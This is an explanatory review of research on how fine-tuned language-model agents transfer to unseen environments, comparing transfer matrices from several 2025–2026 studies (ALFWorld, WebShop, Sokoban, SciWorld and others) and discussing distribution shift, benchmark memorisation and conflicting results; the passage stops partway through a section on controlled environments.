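# Out-of-distribution generalisation of fine-tuned agents: evidence, cost and the step from synthetic to real benchmarks

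## What does it mean for a fine-tuned agent to generalise out of distribution?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Developers usually start with a general-purpose model and fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of tasks of the kind they care about. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is how well the fine-tuned agent does on tasks that differ from its training tasks in some stated way, such as a different website layout or tools it has never called.

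Out-of-distribution generalisation matters because developers tend to test agents in environments unlike those where people use them. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, point out that most evaluations train and test in the same environment, sometimes on the same tasks, while users will bring environments with different background knowledge, observations and actions. Most controlled studies of the question, including those that supply the definitions and transfer scores below, use open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The frontier systems of 2026 are far larger, and the definitions are more likely than the scores to apply to them.

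### The agent loop and two ways of training

An environment is the setting an agent acts in, made up of tools, states, rules and scoring. ALFWorld, for example, is a text simulation of a household. The agent receives an instruction, such as to put a washed apple in the fridge. It writes an action ("take apple"), and the environment returns an observation, a line or two of text describing the result. If the action is invalid, the observation is "Nothing happens." This loop repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of turns, and the environment then gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. One complete attempt is a rollout, and its record is a trajectory. At every step, the agent's input is the whole history so far, including its own earlier actions.

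Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate trajectories produced by an expert, usually a stronger model. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes each training example as a pair: the history up to some turn, and the action the expert took next. A trajectory of twenty turns therefore yields twenty examples, each with a definite right answer. But an expert seldom makes a beginner's mistakes, so the data contain few histories from which the student could learn what to do after making one. In a software-repair example from the same paper, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over and fixed it.

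In reinforcement fine-tuning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, the environment scores them, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Xi and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent tries the apple task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each action in a successful attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each action in a failed attempt gets about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

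Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report an example of that last case in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed near zero in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, even after extensive RL, so they had to give it SFT on expert demonstrations first. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two methods. SFT gives dense feedback, but on the expert's histories, while RL gives feedback on the agent's own histories, but that feedback is sparse.

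### In-domain and out-of-distribution tests

Liu and colleagues draw the clearest formal distinction between in-domain and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. Both start with a collection of environments, each with its own set of tasks. For an in-domain test, the experimenter splits the tasks of every environment into separate training and validation sets, so the agent is tested on new tasks in environments it trained in. For an OOD test, the experimenter splits the environments instead, so the agent is tested in environments it did not train in. Because few agent environments are public, Liu and colleagues train in one of their four at a time and test in the other three.

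The condition is easy to check, but it doesn't set a minimum difference between the two environments. The same paper describes SciWorld's manipulation tasks as similar to ALFWorld's, but set in a laboratory instead of a home. Training in one and testing in the other meets the definition, and so does training on a shopping site and testing on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

Researchers also disagree about where one environment ends and another begins. Liu and colleagues call a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay "in-domain". The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the same kind of move, from American Airlines' booking site to Delta's, as generalisation to a new environment. A result that is "OOD" in the survey's usage could therefore be "in-domain" in Liu and colleagues', so it helps to say what changed rather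 than which label applies.

| Distance from training | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New task | The instruction and starting state; tools and rules stay | An agent trained to put apples in fridges has to put a mug on a shelf |
| New difficulty | The task needs more steps or more searching | Training on easy shopping requests, testing on hard ones |
| Changed tools | Names, formats or behaviour of the tools | A parameter field called "arguments" becomes "args" |
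| New environment | Layout, states and permitted actions; the kind of task stays | From one airline's booking site to another's |
| New domain | The kind of task, and usually everything above | From household chores to web search |
| Synthetic to real | The origin of the environment | From a programmed shop to tasks on existing websites |
| Live use | Anything, and it keeps changing | A service withdraws a tool while people depend on the agent |

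The table's rows are ordered by how much of the setting changes, which need not match how far an agent's score falls. Some rows also depend on the model. Xi and colleagues sort tasks into easy and hard by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves them in eight attempts, so their "hard" tasks are hard for that model. The survey adds a smaller change than any in the table, where only the wording differs. In its example, an agent should treat "book a flight to San Francisco" and a slangy request to get to the Bay Area as the same task.

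The step from synthetic to real is a different kind of change from the others, because it concerns where the data come from and can occur alongside any of them. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 619 experiments on language models, found very few studies that directly compared results on generated and natural data. The review predates most work on agents.

### Four kinds of shift, and why they compound

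Shifts between training and test also differ in which part of the agent's loop changes. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) name four such shifts.

A query shift changes what the user asks or how they ask it. For example, the request may leave out a detail or sit inside a paragraph of irrelevant background. An action shift changes the tools. A tool may get a new name, or keep its name but behave differently. The order of two tools may also be reversed, so that the agent now needs the output of B before it can call A. An observation shift changes what the tools return, for example a plain-text log instead of the structured data seen in training, or an empty reply with no warning. A domain shift changes all three but keeps the underlying structure of the problem, so a good plan from the old domain would still work if the agent could translate it to the new one.

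Statisticians use a different distinction, between covariate shift and label shift, which explains why some action shifts are harder to handle than others. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. In a label shift, the same input now has a different right answer. For example, one tool in the tests of Lv and colleagues multiplied a value by 0.5 during training and multiplies it by 0.1 afterwards. An agent that uses only the tool's name faces a label shift, and nothing in its input would reveal the error. But the tool's new description states the new factor, so an agent that reads it faces only a covariate shift, in which the input is unfamiliar but contains enough information to get the answer right. Tests like this therefore measure whether a fine-tuned agent reads its instructions or relies on what it memorised in training.

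Distribution shift also affects ordinary classifiers, but in an agent its effects can carry over from one step to the next. A program that labels photographs handles each one separately, so a blurred photograph causes at most one wrong label. An agent's observation at one step becomes part of the history it uses at every later step. If a search wrongly returns nothing and the agent concludes that the kitchen has no apple, it may spend its remaining turns in the bedroom, and each turn adds more unfamiliar text to its input.

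Suppose a shift raises the chance of an error from 1% to 3% per decision. A classifier's accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, but the success rate of an agent that needs thirty correct decisions in a row falls from 74% (0.99³⁰) to 40% (0.97³⁰), assuming independent errors.

Real errors are not independent, though. Agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover, and sometimes one mistake causes the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law. It reports that outcomes look more like two clusters, runs that go well and runs that go completely wrong. The thirty-step figures are best read as showing only the direction of the effect.

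An agent can also leave its training distribution without anyone changing the environment, which the in-domain/OOD split hides. Lauffer and colleagues embedded the trajectories of student and expert models and found that the two drifted further apart as the trajectories went on. The student's own deviations had produced histories that the expert's demonstrations did not cover. This is less of a problem in RL because the model trains on histories it generated itself, but those histories still come only from the training environments.

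### Held-in gain, held-out gain and the gap

To measure transfer, experimenters commonly fill in a transfer matrix, a table of scores with training environments as rows and test environments as columns. Write S(i, j) for the score in environment j after training in environment i, and S(0, j) for the score of the model before that training. Then, following the definitions of Xi and colleagues:

- the held-in gain for i is S(i, i) − S(0, i), the improvement in the environment the agent trained in;
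- the held-out gain for i is the average of S(i, j) − S(0, j) over every other environment j.

The generalisation gap is the held-in gain minus the held-out gain. For example, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld and tested it there and in four other environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game) and BabyAI (a grid world).

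| | ALFWorld (held in) | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.56 | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 67.00 |
| After training | 92.00 | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 72.91 |
| Change | +65.44 | +5.72 | −1.60 | +2.50 | +5.91 |

The held-in gain is 65.44 points. The held-out gain is the mean of the last four changes, 3.13 points, so the gap is 62.31 points. The average gain over all five environments is 15.59 points, but more than four fifths of that comes from the environment the agent trained in. The held-out gain is also an average, so it doesn't show the small loss on SearchQA.

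The size of an OOD gain also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues report that adding irrelevant text to the observations during training raised OOD performance by 33.4% for one agent trained in WebShop. This figure compares the agent with one trained without the added text. Success rates summed over the three unseen environments were 39.8 points without the added text and 53.1 with it, but the model had scored 54.0 before RL. Measured against that model, the improved agent's held-out gain is about −0.3 points per environment. The added text was useful because it undid most of the damage from RL, but the percentage alone could be misread as showing that training made the agent better at unfamiliar tasks.

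"Generalise" has several meanings in this literature. For Zhang and colleagues, a generalisable agent performs consistently well across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those absent from its fine-tuning data. This standard covers the level and evenness of the scores, but not how much training added to them. They propose reporting the standard deviation of scores across categories alongside the average. If each environment in the table above counts as a category, the standard deviation rises from 15.0 before training to 24.9 after it. The same training run therefore improved generalisation as measured by held-out gain, but worsened it as measured by evenness. Liu and colleagues aim to lose as little performance as possible elsewhere while the in-domain score rises. Held-out gain is the most direct measure of what fine-tuning does. Someone deciding whether to deploy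 an agent would also want the raw scores, because an agent that gains ten points from a starting score of five still scores only 15.

### Out of which distribution?

Before a model is fine-tuned, its developer pre-trains it on text, up to 36 trillion tokens (word fragments) for the Qwen family. An environment that is absent from the fine-tuning data may therefore be well covered in the pre-training text, which outsiders generally cannot inspect.

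In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics questions, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither did so for any problem in a newer set, LiveMathBench. Memorisation also distorted measured gains. RL with random rewards, which carry no information about right answers, raised the MATH-500 score of a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 but did not reliably improve its score on freshly generated arithmetic. Subtracting the model's score from before training therefore does not fully correct for memorisation, because training can bring out what the model had already memorised, which looks like a gain.

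The experiment used mathematics problems, and it does not show that ALFWorld or WebShop leaked into any model's pre-training data. But both environments came out well before Qwen2.5's release in 2024, and Xi et al. and Lv et al. measure transfer in that model family, so leakage is hard to dismiss.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for the common practice of claiming, without checking, that test data differ from training data. It reports that the practice is growing and attributes this mainly to large, general-purpose training corpora, many of them closed. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD as blurry for models trained on web-scale text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) guaranteed a real shift by training a model from scratch on simple stories free of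 spelling mistakes and testing it on stories with typos. Doing the same with a capable agent would be too expensive.

Experimenters can state the shift relative to all the fine-tuning data. One of the two models that Liu and colleagues started from had already gone through SFT on trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. When they then trained it with RL in WebShop and tested it in SciWorld, the test was OOD for the RL stage but not for the fine-tuning as a whole. Only Sokoban was outside both stages, and they report the two cases separately. A usable claim includes the model, every environment used in any stage of fine-tuning, and how the test differs. For most models, it is unknown whether pre-training included something like the test.

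## How much does training in one environment help in another?

Fine-tuning an agent with reinforcement learning in one environment usually raises its score there by tens of points, but changes its score in other environments by only a few points on average. Xi and colleagues found a small average gain across five environments, while Liu and colleagues found mostly losses across four. Both groups worked with open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the much larger frontier systems of 2026.

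### Five environments and a small average gain

Xi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Instruct, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters, in each of their five environments, then tested every copy in all five. The test sets had between 90 and 400 tasks, and each score is an average over eight attempts per task. In ALFWorld, SearchQA and TextCraft, an attempt scores 1 or 0. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so a WebShop score of 34 doesn't mean the agent bought the right product 34% of the time.

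The table shows the change in points for the 7B model. Rows are training environments, and brackets mark the held-in gains. The last two columns give the mean held-out gain for each model size.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out, 7B | Held-out, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | (+57.9) | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 | +6.3 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | (+14.9) | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 | +4.7 |
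| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | (+47.3) | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | (+65.4) | +5.9 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | (+21.8) | −3.2 | +1.4 |

Held-in gains ranged from about 15 to 79 points across both models. The mean held-out gain was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, in each case less than a tenth of the mean held-in gain.

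Of the 40 held-out scores behind those means, 28 rose and 12 fell. Every 7B agent trained in another environment improved on BabyAI, by 10.6 points on average. Without BabyAI as a test, the 7B mean held-out gain drops from 3.4 to 1.7 points. Scores on ALFWorld and SearchQA did not improve on average, which Xi and colleagues attribute to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback in those environments. In the abstract of the ICML version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, they changed their description of transfer from "weaker" to "unstable", which fits the table better.

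The largest gain came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop, perhaps because the agent learned to write better searches. In one sample rollout, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products. In another, the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and chose the right item. An agent trained in ALFWorld did not pick up this skill. When tested in SearchQA, it repeated nearly the same search until it failed.

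Transfer from easy to hard tasks within one environment was far stronger. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B model went from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in TextWorld, a family of text games, where training in a simple setting improved scores in all the more complex ones. Agents therefore seem to learn much that applies throughout one environment, such as how to phrase actions and where to look for things, but is useless in a new one.

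How useful an environment is for training also depends on the model. TextCraft was the worst choice for the 3B model and the best for the 7B model. Performance changed in the same direction for both models in only 14 of the 20 pairs of training and held-out environments, even though the models are from the same family and were trained the same way.

### Why BabyAI training damaged WebShop scores

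After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, the largest loss in the study. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on this list and so failed to work out valid actions for itself in WebShop.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by hiding the list during training. Some of their other results don't fit it. The 3B model trained on the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model's scores in ALFWorld and TextCraft rose slightly after BabyAI training, though neither environment lists valid actions. If dependence on the list were the whole explanation, those scores should have fallen too. The 3B model did lose 8.7 points in ALFWorld, so perhaps the dependence is real but affects different environments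 in different models.

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort failed attempts into eight types. Inconsistency, such as forgetting a result or repeating a finished step, made up 4.3% of WebShop failures when the agent had trained on WebShop and 21.9% when it had trained in a different environment. They suggest that agents lose track when a new environment returns large amounts of text.

### Training in several environments

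If training in one environment transfers too little to others, the obvious remedy is to train in more of them. Xi and colleagues took 7B agents already trained in one environment and trained them in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs.

Agents trained in two environments in turn mostly kept what they had learned in the first. Their scores there fell by 2.0 points on average, and the largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. In the second environment, 15 of the 20 scores were lower than those of agents trained only there, with an average shortfall of 2.3 points, although the paper describes the scores as matching or exceeding those of such agents. Most of the shortfalls are small, but an agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, against 88.8 for one trained only in BabyAI.

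The scores in the three environments outside each pair measure OOD generalisation. Averaged over all 20 pairs, they were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. The agent also did well in the second environment it trained in, but the extra training added almost nothing elsewhere. Two environments may be too few for variety to help.

The average again hides large gains and losses. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, higher than training in either one alone. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 49.7, although each alone had raised it, so the effects of two environments evidently don't simply add up.

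The order of training also mattered. Agents that trained in BabyAI before SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft, and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld, than agents that trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to moving from an easy environment to a hard one. But in WebShop, agents that trained in the reverse order scored 10.7 points higher, so starting with the easier environment does not always give better results.

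They also tried joint training, in which the agent trains on a random mixture of tasks from all five environments. Training in the five environments one after another gave similar final scores, though with more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. They tried only a few of the possible orders because of the compute required. The result is useful to someone who wants one agent for five known environments, but it doesn't show how the agent would do in unfamiliar ones, because no environment was left out of training for an OOD test.

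*CrossEnv* (2026) tests an intermediate case, in which a single task requires an agent to work across several environments. At all three model sizes tested, its agents improved on combinations of environments that did not appear together in training. The agents had already seen each environment in training, however, so this is a smaller shift than moving to a new one.

### Four environments, and mostly losses

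Liu and colleagues used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment for 150 steps, repeated each run with three random seeds, and averaged success rates over the last four checkpoints.

The untrained model scored near zero in WebShop and SciWorld, so a drop in performance there would have been impossible to see. The experiments therefore used two other starting points. The WebShop-primed checkpoint had gone through 20 steps of RL in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. The SFT checkpoint had learned to imitate a mixture of expert SciWorld trajectories and model-generated ALFWorld and WebShop trajectories, in a ratio of 19:3:1. The table gives the changes for the SFT checkpoint, in percentage points.

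| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Mean elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| ALFWorld | (+60.6) | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | (+28.7) | −5.1 | −4.2 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | (+35.7) | −5.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | (+20.2) | −2.2 |

All twelve held-out scores fell. Of another six from the WebShop-primed checkpoint, four fell by between 5 and 19 points, and two, both on Sokoban, rose by 1.5 points or less. These counts don't show how far the differences exceed the noise between runs, but 16 falls out of 18 would be unlikely by chance.

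### Which environments are better to train in?

Liu and colleagues then looked for properties that distinguish the less damaging training environments and settled on two. State information richness is the amount of information the agent must process at each step, which they measured as the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. They measured it as the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as the maximum of 50.

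| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Rank for preserving other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The top two environments have long states and long attempts, while WebShop has short attempts and ALFWorld has short states. Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, because a match this close could easily arise by chance. Of the 24 ways to order four environments, 5 match the ranking at least as well as attempt length does, and 9 match it at least as well as state length does. Liu and colleagues also chose the two properties after seeing the ranking, and they call the evidence indicative, not conclusive.

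The measure of planning complexity, average attempt length, also has a problem. The SFT checkpoint fails roughly 62% to 86% of the time, depending on the environment, and each failure counts as 50 steps. Failures therefore make up most of the average, and the four environments rank in the same order by failure rate as by attempt length. The measure may reflect little more than how hard each environment is for this model, which could have many causes besides planning.

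A third property, realism, did not explain the ranking. In the most quoted example, an agent trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, scored 13.0 on SciWorld, while one trained on ALFWorld scored 10.0, even though ALFWorld's household tasks resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks. The model had scored 18.0 before RL, so both kinds of training hurt its performance on SciWorld, and Sokoban hurt it less. The example also depends on when training stops. The ALFWorld agent had improved much more in its own environment, so Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for another 150 steps to check whether that mattered. Its in-domain gain rose to 68.4 points, above the ALFWorld agent's 60.6, and its SciWorld score dropped to 9.7.

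The evidence supports the wider claim better than it supports the example. After the extra training, the Sokoban agent still scored 36.9 in WebShop, against 30.5 for the ALFWorld agent, so a realistic setting evidently did not guarantee better transfer. But the comparison includes only one abstract puzzle, so it does not show that realism never helps.

The five-environment study includes both WebShop and ALFWorld, so it provides a partial check on the ranking. For the 7B model, training on WebShop added an average of 7.1 points in the other three environments, and training on ALFWorld added 2.3. For the 3B model, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4. Both results match the order Liu and colleagues found. The reversal of TextCraft between the 3B and 7B models is harder to reconcile with any fixed list of good environments. If a property predicts transfer, it probably depends on both the environment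 and the model.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) directly measures transfer between six social environments, including negotiation and scheduling, using a 4B model. Transfer was clearest between environments with a similar structure of interaction, such as two games about dividing up items. A high score in the training environment did not predict good transfer. The agent trained in a marketplace environment did very well there, but the training had an average effect close to zero on the other five. The researchers then used the measured transfer between environments to choose an order for training in several of them. *Gym-V* (2026), which uses visual environments, also reports that transfer between multi-turn games was sparse and fragile, and that training on one game sometimes reduced performance on another.

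### Adding irrelevant text

Changing a property and measuring the effect gives better evidence than ranking four environments. Liu and colleagues could test state information richness this way because they could lengthen the observations without changing the task, the rewards or the correct actions. In ALFWorld they added sentences about irrelevant objects, such as a rusty pan. In WebShop they added advertisements and irrelevant product details, and in Sokoban they listed objects outside the walls, where the agent could never go.

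They trained with and without this text in three environments, from both starting checkpoints. In all six comparisons, the summed score in unseen environments was higher with the added text. Of the 15 individual scores, 11 rose, three fell and one did not change. RL lowered the agent's score by an average of 6.8 points per unseen environment without the text and 4.0 points with it, so the text reduced the loss by about 40%. Only one of the 15 scores was higher than before RL.

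Some of the percentages in the paper don't follow from the underlying scores. For training in ALFWorld from the WebShop-primed checkpoint, the paper reports an improvement of 32.6%, but the scores give 19.9%.

The amount of added text needs tuning, because too little had no visible effect and too much made the task hard to learn. Liu and colleagues recommend raising the amount until the in-domain score starts to drop noticeably. When training from the SFT checkpoint, they added text to only half of the rollouts to keep training manageable.

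The experiment shows that adding deliberately irrelevant text during training helps. The paper treats this as causal evidence that richer states help, but the agent may simply have learned to ignore clutter. The experiment didn't test states that are long because they contain a lot of useful information, which could have a different effect.

### SFT warm-up and step-by-step reasoning

The two starting checkpoints also let us compare RL with and without an earlier round of SFT, which Liu and colleagues call a warm-up. The warm-up helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell by 56% from the WebShop-primed checkpoint, but by only 11% from the SFT checkpoint. Less than 5% of the warm-up data came from WebShop, and those trajectories had not been filtered for success. Even a little exposure to an environment apparently makes the model's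 skill there more durable.

The effect reversed on Sokoban, which was not in the warm-up data. Training on ALFWorld or WebShop raised Sokoban scores slightly when it started from the WebShop-primed checkpoint, but lowered them by 4 to 5 points when it started from the SFT checkpoint. Liu and colleagues conclude that a warm-up makes skills it doesn't cover easier to lose. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only one environment outside the warm-up data, and the model scored below 15% there to begin with.

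Two scores in this comparison also differ between the paper's tables. After ALFWorld training, the SFT checkpoint's WebShop score is 17.8 in the warm-up table but 30.5 in the main results table, and the WebShop-primed checkpoint's is 10.8 in the first and 15.2 in the second. The main table's values recur elsewhere in the paper. The values 10.8 and 17.8 also recur, but as ALFWorld scores after WebShop training, without and with added text, so the discrepancy is probably a copying error. The warm-up looks more protective with the main table's values.

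Step-by-step reasoning had the largest effect in some cases. In the standard runs, the model writes out its reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues repeated the runs with the model writing only the action, in both training and testing. Without the reasoning, the model trained on ALFWorld from the SFT checkpoint scored 1.0% on WebShop instead of 30.5%. Most other scores in unseen environments also fell, although Sokoban scores rose in three of five cases.

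Training in Sokoban from the SFT checkpoint raised the agent's score there by 60.7 points without reasoning and 35.7 with it, but its scores in all three other environments were lower without reasoning. An experimenter who looked only at the Sokoban scores would have turned reasoning off. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents without reasoning learn shortcuts that work only in the training environment. However, they don't report how the starting checkpoints perform without reasoning, so some of the drop in the other environments may come from the lack of reasoning during the test and would have occurred without any RL.

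### One pair of environments, opposite results

Two groups trained agents in ALFWorld and tested them in WebShop. The WebShop score of a 7B model rose from 28.6 to 34.3 in the study by Xi and colleagues but fell from 34.4 to 15.2 in the study by Liu and colleagues.

*CAST* (2026) explains that WebShop has two metrics, a match score that gives partial credit and a success rate that counts only perfect matches. Xi and colleagues report the match score, while Liu and colleagues report the success rate.

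| Model and starting point | Metric | WebShop before | After ALFWorld training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (Xi and colleagues) | Partial credit | 15.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Xi and colleagues) | Partial credit | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebShop-primed (Liu and colleagues) | Success rate | 34.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT (Liu and colleagues) | Success rate | 38.3 | 30.5 |

An agent could improve on one metric and get worse on the other, for example by buying more products that nearly match and fewer that match perfectly. The difference in metrics may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but neither group reports both, so the size of the effect is unknown.

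The starting checkpoint is a more likely explanation. The untrained Llama model could hardly complete any WebShop tasks, and 20 steps of RL in WebShop had just raised its score to 34.4%. The fall to 15.2% therefore means that the agent forgot part of its recent training, though it still did better than the original model. The Qwen models had no WebShop fine-tuning to forget. Their closest equivalent is the sequential experiment, in which a 7B agent was trained fully in WebShop and then in ALFWorld, and its WebShop score went from 86.5 to 86.0. Perhaps a skill is easier to lose after 20 steps than after training has converged, but neither group tested this.

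Fragile WebShop skills can't be the whole explanation either, because the studies' results also differ in the reverse direction, when agents train in WebShop and are tested in ALFWorld. After WebShop training, the WebShop-primed Llama's ALFWorld score fell from 25.8 to 10.8, and that checkpoint had never trained in ALFWorld. The 7B Qwen model lost only 2.4 points, and the 3B model gained 9.9.

Longer training does not seem to cause the loss in WebShop. The WebShop-primed Llama lost more there than the Qwen agent, even though it had learned less in ALFWorld, where it reached 73.0 and Qwen reached 92.0. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of Sokoban training, WebShop scores rose slightly, from 15.0 to 15.8 and from 34.0 to 36.9.

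Turn limits also differed. Xi and colleagues allowed 30 turns in ALFWorld during training and 20 turns in every test, while Liu and colleagues allowed 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. A limit that is the same before and after training can lower an agent's score only if training makes the agent take more turns. An agent used to 50 turns in ALFWorld might well run out of turns in WebShop, but 15 should usually be enough, because successful WebShop attempts seem to take about eight steps, estimated from the published averages.

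The two remaining differences, the base model and the way each harness presents the task, changed together. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that changing the model alone can turn a gain into a loss. After training on identical mathematics data, Qwen3's and Gemma-3's scores moved in opposite directions on many OOD tests. Those tests did not involve agents, but the same could happen here.

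The harnesses also differ. Liu and colleagues list the admissible actions in all four environments, and their sample WebShop prompt includes only the two most recent observations. Xi and colleagues give the agent the full history and no list of actions in WebShop. Any training that teaches an agent to write well-formed actions can help it more when it has no list. Harness effects can be large. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the untrained 7B Qwen model's WebShop match score rose from 26.4 to 46.2 when it was prompted to reason before each action. That 19.8-point gain is more than three times the gain Xi and colleagues found from ALFWorld training.

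The two results are therefore compatible. For now, the safest reading is that training an untuned Qwen model in ALFWorld helps it a little in WebShop, and that the same training can erase WebShop skills that a Llama model has just learned. Separating the causes would require running both models in the same harness, from matched starting points, and scoring them on both metrics.

### Larger models

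In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model with 357 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. The training environment simulated the customer-support department of a computer-parts retailer, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model's pass rate on 150 new tasks in the same environment rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

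Its scores also rose on all four outside tests. They rose by 2.0 and 4.5 points on two sets of function-calling exercises, 7.4 points on the customer-service test τ²-Bench Retail, and 6.8 points on Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks across 32 applications. The average outside gain of 5.2 points is nearly half the gain in the training environment, a far higher ratio than in the five-environment study.

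Scale is only one possible reason. The tests were also closer to the training environment, since τ²-Bench Retail is itself customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is stronger evidence of transfer because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. Over three runs, the share of Toolathlon tasks that the agent solved every time rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. However, the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the environment, and they trained only one model in one environment. They credit the environment's quality and realism, but they didn't compare it with a simpler one, so they can't show that either was responsible.

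*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a similar gain on τ²-Bench Retail, 9.8 points, after RL on about 2,000 tasks drawn from a collection of 1,000 synthetic tool environments. The model also gained 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, another tool-use test, and its scores in mathematics, science and coding held steady or rose slightly. The models and starting points differ too much to tell whether training in 1,000 environments helped more than training in one.

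Large models still have room to gain or lose in the environments used by the smaller studies. According to *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B succeeds on only 17.2% of WebShop tasks when prompted without further training. Lu and colleagues report 66.5% for a 7B model trained in WebShop.

For frontier systems, even the sign of the average held-out change is unknown. The 3B and 7B models had almost the same mean held-out gain, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Frontier systems have also been trained extensively before anyone fine-tunes them further, which makes them more like the Llama checkpoints that had skills to lose than like a model starting from scratch. The most important question for a developer is whether those skills would be as durable as the 7B Qwen agent's WebShop training or as fragile as the primed Llama's,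 and both outcomes occurred among the small models.

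## Which changes make a fine-tuned agent fail?

A fine-tuned agent is most likely to fail when a task changes something that was constant throughout training, such as what a tool does or the order in which the agent must use its tools. Format changes, such as plain text in place of structured data, hurt performance much less. Most of the evidence comes from one study of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the much larger frontier systems of 2026 may have different weaknesses.

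### Changing one thing at a time

A transfer matrix shows that an agent's score falls in a new environment, but not why, because environments such as BabyAI and WebShop differ in several ways at once. In a controlled environment, the experimenter writes every part and can change one while holding the rest fixed, so any fall in the score is due to that change.

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, also measure how far each test lies from the training data. Their agents are small control programs, not language models. During training, every state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. They then widen this range in five bands and sample test states from each. They generate the optimal policy together with the environment, so they know the right action even for states far outside the training range.

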